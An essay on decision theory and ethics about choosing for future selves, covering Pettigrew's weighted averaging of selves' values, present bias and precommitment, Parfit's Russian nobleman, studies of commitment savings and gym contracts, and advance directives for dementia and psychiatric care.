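The theorem uses straight-line distance, which Pettigrew defends with five conditions. One is that two people don't move further apart when they form the same opinion about something new. Another is that if someone ranks two sports in the same order as a friend and then swaps their own ratings of them, they should end up further from the friend, and two swaps of the same size should move them equally far. Adding up squared differences satisfies this condition, but adding up unsquared differences doesn't.

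Pettigrew admits that every way of combining opinions lacks some attractive feature. It is also unclear why the selves should want a compromise close to their ratings, since the officer presumably cares more about which job she gets. And the theorem doesn't show which weights to use. Giving the present self a weight of 1 and all the others 0 still produces a weighted average, so the argument doesn't refute the view that only present values count.

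### Describing outcomes in more detail

An average can conflict with what everyone in the group prefers. In an example from Pettigrew, Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both rate at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. If it is a biopic of the president, Maura will rate it at 3 and Noni at −5. If it is a political drama set in the city, they will do the reverse. Each is 75% sure that it is the kind she likes, so each rates going at 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1. The average of these ratings is also 1, so they should go. But if we first average their ratings of each kind of film, both the biopic and the drama score −1, so they should stay at home. The advice therefore depends on how finely we describe the outcomes, a problem raised by the philosopher Matthias Hild.

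The same thing can happen within one life. Suppose a man rates adopting a girl called Sophie at 2, whether she turns out to be quiet or outgoing, and thinks the two equally likely. He rates not adopting at 1 and always will. He knows that if he adopts her, he will convince himself without any evidence that she is 75% likely to be quiet. He will then rate having a quiet daughter at 6 and an outgoing one at −10, so his later self will also rate adopting at 2. If we don't distinguish the two kinds of daughter, he should adopt, because both selves rate adopting above not adopting. But if we score each kind separately and weight his two selves equally, a quiet Sophie scores 4 and an outgoing one −4. By his present beliefs these are equally likely, so adopting scores 0, which is less than the 1 for not adopting, and he shouldn't adopt.

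The advice changes because the later self's rating of 2 depends on the later self's beliefs, and the finer description replaces those beliefs with the present self's. In Pettigrew's 2018 manuscript, the father's beliefs change because he gets evidence about what Sophie is like, and Pettigrew calculates that the advice still reverses. But his probabilities give Sophie the same chance of being an introvert whatever evidence the father gets. With probabilities that match the evidence, adopting scores 2 under both descriptions. The objection therefore seems to apply to fewer cases than Pettigrew allows, though it still applies to people who expect their later beliefs to go beyond the evidence.

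He replies that we should describe outcomes in enough detail that further information wouldn't change how any past, present or possible future self rates them. This seems right for Maura and Noni, who agree about going only because they make opposite predictions about the film. But it would be hard to follow for someone deciding whether to adopt, who would have to list everything any of their possible later selves might care about.

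### Which selves deserve more weight?

Pettigrew thinks rationality places hardly any constraints on the weights, but he suggests some considerations for setting them. He doesn't think the weights have to be equal, partly because a person would then have to give a self fifty years away as much say as the self making the decision, and might not recognise the resulting choices as their own. The philosopher Peter Railton discussed a similar complaint about utilitarianism, which requires people to count strangers as much as themselves.

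Equal weights can also make it too easy to abandon one's values. Imagine someone in an oppressive society, which their past and present selves rate at 2. They could campaign for reforms, and all their selves would rate the reformed society at 4. Or they could learn to love the society as it is, so that their future self would rate it at 10. With equal weights, learning to love oppression scores (2 + 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.67, which is higher than the 4 for reform. We could refuse to give any weight to a self with appalling values, but that wouldn't resolve milder cases, in which someone gives up a harmless ambition because another one is easier to satisfy.

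To avoid this, Pettigrew uses Parfit's idea that our connections to our later selves can vary in strength. A person might give more weight to selves who will share more of their memories and beliefs, which usually means those closer in time. They might also give more weight to selves with similar values. Pettigrew would measure similarity with the same kind of distance he uses to defend averages, but only over outcomes the decision could produce.

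One attraction of this weighting is that a later self can't easily win by wanting something more intensely. If the officer rated police work at 100 instead of 10, her values would be further from Aneri's, so they would get less weight. This works only if the weight shrinks quickly enough as the distance grows. If doubling the distance cuts the weight by less than half, a sufficiently extreme officer can still get her way.

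A more serious worry is that these weights favour present values most strongly when the choice of values matters most. A self who nearly agrees with Aneri gets a lot of weight but has little effect on what she does. The police officer could change her decision much more, but gets less weight because the officer's values are further from her present ones. Pettigrew objected to relying on present values alone because people need a way to escape them. Averaging provides less of an escape the more steeply someone discounts values that differ from their present ones.

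Closeness can also conflict with what a person wants to become. Giang wants to value frivolity more, so he might want to give extra weight to a later self who does, even though that self's values are further from his own. In a review of the book, David Strohmaier (2021) suggests that such higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages they get, especially since they come up again in the chapter on closeness.

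### Do past values count?

Blandine gave up music for particle physics. On the day a university offers her a place, some friends ask her to join their band. Should it matter that she spent years wanting to be a musician? The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision on what one wanted ten years ago, and many people would agree. Parfit once wanted to be a poet, but it isn't obvious that this gave him any reason to write poems after he stopped wanting to be one.

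Brandt considered a possible counterexample, which he attributed to Parfit and James Griffin. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his life and is proud of facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If we think he shouldn't call one, we may be giving weight to his past values. But Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, who is moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà*, converts, and has a fatal car accident on the way home. Few people would object to her calling a priest. If Pettigrew is right, Bill's present values are enough to explain our reaction to him.

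Pettigrew's own argument begins with Roshni, whose grandmother worked long hours to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling and later gave up painting and walking to teach Roshni. Roshni knows that her grandmother, who has died, wanted her to go to university. She is slightly inclined not to go, but it seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Similarly, Blandine has her place at university only because her earlier selves stayed in to practise and study when they could have been out with friends. Pettigrew concludes that she may give their wishes some weight. He also argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices are obliged to give some weight to the wishes of those who made them, and that the minimum weight grows with the size of the sacrifice.

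The cases clearly differ, because Roshni's grandmother never stopped valuing education, whereas Blandine changed her mind about music. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves didn't change their minds either, but ceased to exist with their values intact, as the grandmother did. This is convincing only if we already think of Blandine as a series of selves, because if she is one person who has lost interest in music, no one is left to be disappointed.

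Pettigrew's definition of a sacrifice causes a further problem. He wants to prevent people from creating obligations by doing unwanted favours, so he says an action isn't a sacrifice if the person expects compensation for it or would receive compensation if their plan succeeded. On this definition, a teenager who practises every evening to become a musician seems to be making an investment rather than a sacrifice. Pettigrew suggests that Blandine's earlier selves may have been trying to give her a good choice of careers, which would count as a sacrifice. But people who work hard towards an ambition usually want to achieve it, so the principle may not apply to many of the ambitions they later abandon.

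Even when past values count, they may not change the decision. Suppose Blandine used to rate the band at 10 and physics at 2, and that she now rates them at 3 and 8 and always will. The band scores higher only if her past selves get more than 5/13 (about 38%) of the total weight. She could therefore take their sacrifices seriously and still go to university.

### Paying twice for a change of mind

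If the weights depend on closeness to the present self, they change as time passes. A few days into police training, Aneri might still prefer a post with some independence. Years later, once she holds an officer's values, she might prefer a post without it. A trader could charge her a small fee to swap the second post for the first, and another fee later to swap back, leaving her in a post she could have had for nothing.

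This differs from the money pump against cyclic preferences, because Aneri's ranking is consistent at each time. Arif Ahmed argued in 2018 that Parfit's account of connectedness leads to such losses even when a person's basic tastes stay the same, because some connections fade quickly and others slowly. An hour from now, you will have forgotten most of what you are thinking now. But one more hour hardly changes how connected you are to your self a year from now, because only lasting memories and traits will be left by then.

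If you discount in this way, you may plan to wait for a larger, later benefit and then change your mind when a smaller, earlier one arrives, as a person with present bias does. A trader can charge you for both decisions. Ahmed concluded that such discounting is irrational.

His argument assumes that a rational person discounts in the same way whatever the date. Pettigrew disagrees, because you will remember more of the day your first child is born than of an uneventful day, and so may feel closer to tomorrow's self on the day of the birth. But he accepts that some people's days are much alike, and that a trader could exploit them if they discounted as Parfit suggests. He therefore has to deny that being open to exploitation makes a person irrational.

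Pettigrew begins with beliefs. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Andi is under 5 feet tall but only 40% sure that Andi is under 6 feet. They will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under 5 feet, and will accept £4 in return for paying out £10 if Andi is under 6 feet. Whatever Andi's height, they lose at least £5. This loss alone doesn't show that they should replace their beliefs, because no other set of beliefs would do better in every possible bet. Pettigrew thinks a further mathematical result does show this: some other set would do better on average over all the bets they might face, however things turned out.

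He argues that we can't calculate such an average for changing preferences, because we would need one fixed set of utilities to score the results. He imagines someone who prefers *Hamilton* to *In the Heights* in the morning but has the opposite preference in the afternoon. They pay for a *Hamilton* ticket and then pay again to swap it, although they could have had the *In the Heights* ticket free. If they had preferred *In the Heights* all day, they would have avoided the fees. But on a day when they had to choose in the morning and couldn't swap, that constant preference would have led them to the show they actually liked less that morning.

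This is a good defence of letting one's preferences change, but it doesn't justify every choice that follows from them. The morning self and the afternoon self disagree about the shows, but both would rather have the *In the Heights* ticket free than pay twice for it. If the theatregoer knows about both offers and foresees the change of mind, they should realise in the morning that they would only trade the *Hamilton* ticket back, and save their money. Someone can avoid this loss by taking their later preferences into account when choosing, even if those preferences differ from their current ones.

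### Fernando and Fernanda

Several philosophers have reviewed Pettigrew's book, including Ahmed (*Choosing for Changing Selves, Richard Pettigrew*, 2020) and Bykvist (*Choosing for Changing Selves, by Richard Pettigrew*). In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) uses the case of Fernando's pension to ask how much Pettigrew's proposal helps in practice.

Pettigrew thinks that Fernando should commit 10% of his pension to charity now. In the manuscript, Fernando will later prefer to leave the money to his children, and in the published book, to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. To use invented numbers for the published version, suppose Fernando's utilities are as follows:

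| Fernando's utilities | Now | At retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 8 | 3 |
| Portraits | 4 | 9 |

If Fernando's present self gets more than 0.6 of the weight, he should commit. With a weight of 0.7, for example, charity scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 and portraits score 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. But Burri points out that the strictly rational part of the theory allows any weights that add up to 1, so it can't explain why Fernando should choose charity. The explanation has to come from Pettigrew's suggestion that people favour selves whose memories and values are closer to their own.

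Burri's next example is Fernanda, who now wants to spend her pension on quirky portraits but expects to prefer charity when she retires. If we swap the rows of the table, the same weights give portraits 6.5 and charity 5.5. On these weights, she should commit the money to portraits if she has to make a binding choice now. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say instead that her later values deserve more weight because they are morally better.

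Pettigrew can accept this, because he never claimed to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights. But Burri thinks this flexibility limits the theory's usefulness. If any number of considerations can affect the weights and one another, the theory gives a struggling decision-maker some useful pointers but rarely an answer. It can still serve as a check, since a decision that doesn't fit any set of weights is worth reconsidering. Burri recommends the book anyway, and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

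If we give Fernanda's later self more weight because charity is the better cause, our view about charity decides the case before we average anything. The manuscript version shows how much depends on that view, because Fernando's weights could be exactly the same, yet far fewer people would be sure that his retired self was wrong to put his children first. It may be clearer to keep the moral question separate. Fernanda could accept that portraits best serve her selves taken together and still think that she ought to give the money to charity.

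## When may a present self bind a later one?

Someone who expects to want something different later can try to stop the later self from acting on it. Fernando, for example, could sign away part of his pension decades before he retires. This is precommitment, an act that removes or penalises options a later self might choose. People use it to stick to sensible plans, but it also lets one self overrule another. Whether that is fair depends partly on why the later self would choose differently. The simplest case is one in which the person's tastes never change.

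### Three planners

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who are free to reconsider a plan will stick to it, even if everything turns out as they expected. Often they won't. Take someone with a present-bias factor β of 0.5 and an ordinary discount factor δ of 1, who counts everything in the future at half its value. A task costs them 6 on the day they do it and pays 8 a day later. The task is worth

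the day before: 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = −3 + 4 = 1

on the day: −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −6 + 4 = −2

so they plan to do it and then don't. Strotz described three kinds of people in this position.

The first kind of person doesn't see the reversal coming. If the same task is available every day, this person will plan every evening to do it the next day and never do it. Strotz called such people spendthrifts because he was mainly thinking about saving.

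The second foresees the reversal and chooses the best plan they will actually follow. Strotz called this consistent planning. Here it means admitting that the task won't get done and not buying the materials for it.

The third precommits. The evening before, they would give up anything worth less than 1 to someone who could make them do the task. They could also agree to a fine for not doing it. A fine of more than 2 would be enough if it were payable on the day. A fine payable a day later would need to be more than 4, because they would count it at half its value.

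The three differ more clearly when a job has a deadline. Suppose a tax return is due on Wednesday, and doing it takes 3 units of effort on Monday, 5 on Tuesday and 8 on Wednesday because the help lines get busier.

| Planner | Reasoning on Monday | Files on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the reversal | Tuesday's 5 counts as 2.5, which is less than 3 | Wednesday | 8 |
| Plans around it | "On Tuesday I would put it off until Wednesday, and Wednesday's 8 counts as 4" | Monday | 3 |
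| Precommits | Tuesday is the cheapest day, so make sure of Tuesday | Tuesday | 5 |

The first planner waits again on Tuesday, because 5 now seems worse than half of 8. The second does the work immediately because they can't trust themselves to do it on Tuesday. The third gets what Monday's self wants, but has a larger total burden than the second. Precommitment serves the self who commits, and that self can also be present-biased.

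Strotz saw many examples of precommitment, including insurance policies, savings clubs that paid poor interest, and his own choice to have a nine-month salary paid over twelve months. He thought people would use it even more if they were sure of their future wants and opportunities. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the person with the task will wake up ill, in which case the effort of doing it will lower their utility by 14. Judged from the day before, doing the task while ill is worth 0.5 × (−14) + 0.5 × 8 = −3. A binding commitment is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, so they would no longer pay anything for it.

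### Which discounting avoids reversals?

Discounting at a constant rate never leads to a reversal of this kind. Strotz proved that every other pattern of discounting can, if the weight a person gives to an experience depends on how far away it is.

To see why, let D(s) be the weight on something s days away. Today, the weight on day 11 relative to day 10 is D(11) ÷ D(10). Tomorrow, the same two days will be ten and nine days away, so their relative weight will be D(10) ÷ D(9). If these ratios differ, there will be some pair of rewards that the person ranks one way today and the other way tomorrow. All the ratios must therefore equal the same number k, and with D(0) set at 1 this gives

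D(s) = kˢ

The person in the example gives today a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 0.5. The ratio of each weight to the one before it is 0.5 at first and 1 after that, so the person changes their mind only when one of the two days becomes today.

Strotz's condition restricts how someone may weight events by their distance from the present, but it lets them give extra weight to particular dates. Someone can care more about drinking champagne on their birthday than on other days without their preferences reversing, because their birthday doesn't become more or less special as it approaches.

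People's patience can also change with age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents that may use a different set of weights at every step. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent never reverses its plans, whatever its situation, exactly when for every k there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

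The agent can scale all its remaining weights by the same factor, but can't change their proportions. If on Monday it gives Monday through Thursday weights of 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, then on Wednesday it must still weight Wednesday and Thursday in the ratio 3 to 2.

Breaking this condition can leave an agent with nothing. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward of 1/2 now or wait for 2/3 at the next step, then 3/4, then 4/5, and so on. An agent that always looks exactly one step ahead prefers to wait for the next reward every time, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step values the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to take the third and does. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the loss, judged by the agent's original weights, is limited by how much those weights shift over time, so small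 inconsistencies such as rounding errors do little damage.

But consistent weights can still be foolish. A man of 20 who gives no weight to anything after his sixtieth birthday, and still gives it none at 59, satisfies the condition. The theorem also assumes that the rewards stay the same, so it doesn't apply to Aneri, whose idea of a reward depends on which job she takes.

### Which self is right?

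In the task example, the self who makes the plan has a good case. It halves both the effort and the benefit, so it weighs them fairly against each other and reaches the same conclusion as someone who doesn't discount at all (−6 + 8 = 2). The selves of earlier days and the self who will receive the 8 agree with it, and only the self who has to do the work disagrees.

That self could reply that it is easy to volunteer someone else. If five colleagues vote that the sixth should clean the kitchen, their agreement doesn't make the arrangement fair. The reluctant self isn't necessarily thoughtless either, because present bias can arise even in someone who cares about all their later selves.

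Strotz thought no self had special authority. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", which brings back the problem of comparing utility between individuals. He compared them to a family of brothers. Each year the oldest divides up the income from an estate and then dies, and the next takes over with his own favourites. The brother in charge might set up an irrevocable trust, or give his favourites extra while he can. An economist who wants to respect the family's wishes cannot tell which brother speaks for the family. Strotz concluded that the ethical questions were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

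He would nevertheless trust a Mr Smith of the 1950s to divide his money between the Mr Smiths of 1960 and 1970, and would let him bind himself to that division, as long as it didn't start for a couple of years. He was more worried about commitments that bring pleasure now but harm a later self, such as selling oneself into bondage, and noted that the common law has typically refused to enforce many such contracts.

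This seems a sensible rule for present bias. Mr Smith in 1955 has nothing to gain by favouring either of his later selves, and he shares their tastes. In the task example, too, all the selves value the work at −6 and the reward at 8, and differ only about how much weight the present deserves. Someone whose values are going to change can't appeal to such agreement.

### The Russian nobleman

The best-known case comes from *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973). A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has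 ceased to exist and that the man asking her is only his later self. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, and with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The friend and the crew can ignore later pleas because craving and temptation cloud judgement. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. In that case, the wife is still bound only if the man now asking her to break the promise is, in some sense, not the man she made it to.

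Parfit thinks there is such a sense, because people's connections to their later selves can weaken. We can divide a life into successive selves when enough has changed, as we divide a country's history into periods. The wife may feel that the young man she loved has gone, and that obeying the older man would betray the young one. If the young man has gone, he can't release her from her promise, just as a dead man can't release a friend from a promise to look after his children. Parfit says only that his view of identity makes her attitude more plausible.

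The same view weakens other promises. Parfit accepts that people can promise to help someone and that person's later selves, but he finds it plausible that they can bind only their own present self. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this point against the example. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has signed away an inheritance that belongs to someone else. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed as much as her husband in twenty years, in which case the promise no longer binds her either. If she hasn't changed that much, the husband probably hasn't changed completely. He is no longer a socialist, but he has kept many of his memories and traits, and she made her promise to the whole man, so he may still have some right to release her.

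One reply is that the document is more like a gift than a promise. If the young man already owned the land and gave it away, nobody would think his older self could demand it back, even though he would be poorer. People constantly make decisions their later selves can't undo. But the young man doesn't own the land yet, and he set up the arrangement specifically to defeat the older self who will own it. He is therefore not only leaving his later self with less, as a gift would, but also treating that self's considered opinion as worthless.

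Our sympathy for the wife may also depend on the cause the promise serves. Suppose a young nobleman despises the peasants, fears that he will grow kinder with age, and makes his wife promise never to let him give them any land. His connection to his later self is as weak as the first man's, and he regards his contempt as equally essential to him. Few people would want her to keep this promise. If we react differently to the two men, the division into successive selves can't fully explain our sympathy.

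### How well do people bind themselves?

Even someone with every right to bind a later self can do it badly. Economists have tested this by offering people commitments that have no other advantage. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to survey 1,777 current and former clients and offer 710 of them an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they chose. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. Of the 710 people, 202 (28%) opened one; 140 chose a date and 62 an amount.

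The survey asked people to choose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones, with the earlier sum available either now or in six months. Women who were impatient now but patient about the future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account than other women. For men the difference was under 5 points and could easily have been due to chance. Some people may also have wanted to protect their money from relatives rather than from themselves, although single women seemed at least as keen on the account as married women.

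After a year, clients offered the account had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more than a control group, a difference equal to about 80% of their initial savings. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence is firmer that they were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to have raised their savings by over a fifth. They were also 6 points more likely to have done so than a third group, whom marketers had visited and encouraged to save in ordinary accounts.

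By the end of the year, 110 of the accounts with a date had matured, and the owners of 109 left the money in. That could mean their later selves were glad of the arrangement, but half of all the accounts contained only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, so many owners had little to withdraw.

*When Commitment Fails* describes another experiment in the Philippines, which offered an account with regular instalments and let clients choose their own penalty for missing payments. It reports that average savings rose a great deal, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. One possible explanation is that they chose penalties that were too small. For example, a fine of 1 isn't enough to make the person with the task do it, since they would rather pay 1 than lose 2. They end up with the task undone and 1 unit poorer, which is worse than having made no commitment.

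People may also accept commitments they don't really want. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019 working paper, published in The Review of Economic Studies in 2022) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants could choose either an unconditional 80 dollars or 80 dollars only if they went to the gym a certain number of times in the next four weeks. Choosing the conditional payment makes sense only as a way to push oneself to go.

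| Condition | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| At least 8 visits | 64% |
| At least 12 visits | 49% |
| At least 16 visits | 32% |
| Fewer than 8, 12 or 16 visits | 27% to 34%, depending on the number |

The last row is surprising because someone who struggles to exercise has no reason to risk 80 dollars on exercising less. Yet Carrera and colleagues found that about half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. They ruled out simple confusion between the two offers and concluded that many people misjudge what such contracts are worth to them.

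They also measured the desire for self-control by how much people valued an extra dollar per visit. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value this at about 8 dollars, and someone who values it at more presumably wants the incentive to change their behaviour. By this measure, people did want the incentive, and valued the change at about 1.78 to 3 dollars for each additional visit. But those who wanted it most weren't more likely to accept the contracts. When the researchers told some participants how often they had actually been going, and that members tended to overestimate this, fewer of them signed up to go more.

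People randomly assigned the 12-visit contract made about 3.5 more visits, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that the people who chose contracts to go more lost the equivalent of 8 to 19 dollars each on average. Many missed the target and forfeited the money, and others put off their visits and crammed them in at the end. The estimate counts present bias as a mistake, so it already uses the standard of the self who makes the plan. Even by that standard, most of these contracts left people worse off on average. A payment for each visit would have done more good.

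These findings weaken the argument that we should enforce a commitment simply because the person chose it, though they don't show that all commitments fail. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of commitment savings and concluded that no one product suits everyone. Enforcing a bad choice can do much more harm than the 80 dollars a gym member loses, since a medical directive can lead to death.

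### The contented patient

In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to be one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used her case in *Life's Dominion* (1993) to test the authority of advance directives, documents in which people say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. Suppose that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed after getting dementia. Suppose also that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Should her doctors let her die?

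Dworkin thought the refusal should stand. He distinguished experiential interests, which are in things people enjoy while they are having them, such as a good meal, from critical interests, which are in what people think makes their life as a whole a success, such as raising children well or staying independent. Margo still has experiential interests, and they favour treatment. But she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the only one that is truly hers is the one she held before. She hasn't changed her mind about the directive, because she no longer can. Dworkin therefore thought that treating her, however kind, would override her autonomy.

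The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected in 1995 that this gives too much authority to a person who knew too little. Healthy people often dread dementia without knowing what it would be like for them, and they may sign a directive without much advice. Many people also have no grand plan for their lives and hope only to go on enjoying things. Above all, the patient who now has dementia is the one who will live or die. Dresser thought doctors should look at Margo's present experience, and that a society may refuse to let people with dementia die for the sake of values they can no longer understand.

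In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned whether patients like Margo have lost the ability to value things. Someone with fairly advanced dementia may still want to help other people or feel proud of doing something well. These are more than passing pleasures, even if the person can't fit them into a life story. If Jaworska is right, some patients are closer to the middle-aged Russian than Dworkin supposed, because they have different values and not merely fewer.

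Parfit's idea of successive selves supports the Russian's wife, because it explains why the older man can't release her from her promise, but in Margo's case it supports Dresser. If Margo has too little connection to the woman who signed the directive to be the same person, that woman was deciding whether somebody else should live. Dworkin's argument requires them to be the same person, and most of us do think of them that way. But even if they are, the earlier wishes shouldn't necessarily prevail. We also regard the middle-aged Russian as the same man he was when young, which is why he seems entitled to change his mind.

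### Earlier requests to die

A directive like Margo's asks doctors to withhold treatment. Dutch and Quebec law go further and let people ask in advance for a doctor to end their life.

In 2016 a doctor in a Dutch nursing home performed euthanasia on a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, who had written four years earlier that she wanted it if she ever had to live in a nursing home. Newser's *Dutch Court Clears Way for Euthanasia in Dementia Cases* reports that prosecutors pointed to signs that she might have changed her mind. Alzheimer Europe's *Scope of euthanasia expanded in Dutch law* reports that they also said the doctor hadn't properly consulted her, though the woman's family supported the doctor. A criminal court found that the doctor had acted with due care, but a medical disciplinary tribunal disagreed and issued a warning.

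The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) sided with the criminal court and explained when a doctor may act on such a request:

- The person must have made the request in writing while still able to express their will, and it must specifically cover the time when advanced dementia has made this impossible.
- Doctors may interpret the request in the light of other evidence of what the person intended, and don't have to rely on its wording alone.
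- The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Dementia can be enough for this without another illness.
- The doctor can't proceed if the patient's words or behaviour show that their actual condition isn't the one the request describes.
- There is reason to consult two independent doctors beforehand, not just one.

The Dutch Supreme Court added that a doctor may have grounds to sedate a patient in advance if the patient might behave unpredictably. It also set aside the tribunal's decision because the tribunal had wrongly held that there was no room to interpret the request. The appeals were only meant to clarify the law and had no legal consequences for the people involved, according to the court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020).

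Under these rules, a doctor can act on an earlier request for euthanasia only if the patient's present condition also counts in favour of it. If Margo had left a written request, a doctor couldn't grant it while she was content, because she wouldn't be suffering unbearably. This avoids the starkest conflict between Dworkin and Dresser, but doctors still have to judge whether a patient who can't explain herself is suffering, and whether she is resisting death or just the injection.

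Critics think this still relies too heavily on the document. The Dutch Bishops' Conference's *Kardinaal Eijk reageert op uitspraak Hoge Raad over euthanasie bij demente vrouw* asks whether a declaration signed years before can express what a patient wants now. Doctors rarely act on such requests. The Associated Press (2020) counted fewer than 20 cases involving advanced dementia between 2002, when euthanasia became legal, and the doctor's trial in 2019.

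Quebec tries to settle more of the details beforehand. According to Éducaloi, a legal information service, people with a serious and incurable illness that will leave them unable to consent to care, such as Alzheimer's disease, have been able to request medical aid in dying in advance since 30 October 2024. L'Appui's *Advance request for medical aid in dying* explains that they must describe in detail the symptoms at which they would want it, and they may name one or two trusted people to make sure that others know their wishes. They sign before a notary or two witnesses. The Government of Quebec accepts only the version in an official register, which the doctor or specialised nurse must check before acting. Once the symptoms appear, the person must still meet other conditions.

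The Protecteur du citoyen, Quebec's ombudsman, points out that a person can withdraw or change a request only while they can still consent to care. The request is binding because they lose the power to cancel it just as it becomes possible to use it. Without such a rule, a confused remark could undo a carefully made decision. But the rule is about cancelling the document, and doesn't mean that a doctor may ignore how the patient behaves on the day.

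The two systems deal differently with a request that doesn't quite fit what has happened. A detailed list of symptoms leaves less for others to interpret, but the person has to predict which symptoms they would find intolerable, a kind of prediction that Dresser distrusts. If doctors can consider other evidence, they can correct for a badly worded request, but the decision then depends more on their reading of what the earlier self meant.

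### Self-binding in psychiatry

Some people with bipolar disorder know from experience that they will refuse help when they most need it. A woman who is well might write that if she sleeps three hours a night for a week and starts giving her savings away, her doctors should take her to hospital, even if she insists she has never felt better. People call such a document a self-binding directive or, after Odysseus's Latin name, a Ulysses contract.

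Her case for being bound is stronger than the nobleman's, because she is guarding against an episode that distorts her judgement and then ends, not a considered change of mind. Unlike Margo, she will also be able to say afterwards whether the doctors did the right thing. If she has kept the directive after each of several episodes, she has good evidence about what she wants, and far more than a healthy person has about dementia. She also held the same view before she became ill, so her approval isn't just a product of the treatment, in the way that Aneri's approval of police work would be a product of police work.

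It is hard to decide when the directive should take effect. If her doctors wait until she has plainly lost the ability to decide, she may already have spent the money, and ordinary laws on compulsory treatment might apply anyway. If they act at the first signs, she may just be in a good mood, or she may still be able to weigh her options, which would make her look more like the Russian asking for his land. The directive protects her only if she can't cancel it at any moment, and that gives a great deal of power to whoever decides that she is ill.

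Under the Dutch act on compulsory mental health care, which took effect in 2020, a person can draw up a self-binding declaration that sets out when they should receive treatment against their will, but doctors still need a judge's authorisation to carry it out. The judge can check whether the circumstances it describes have arisen, but a hearing takes time, and a person in a manic episode may empty their bank account within a few days.
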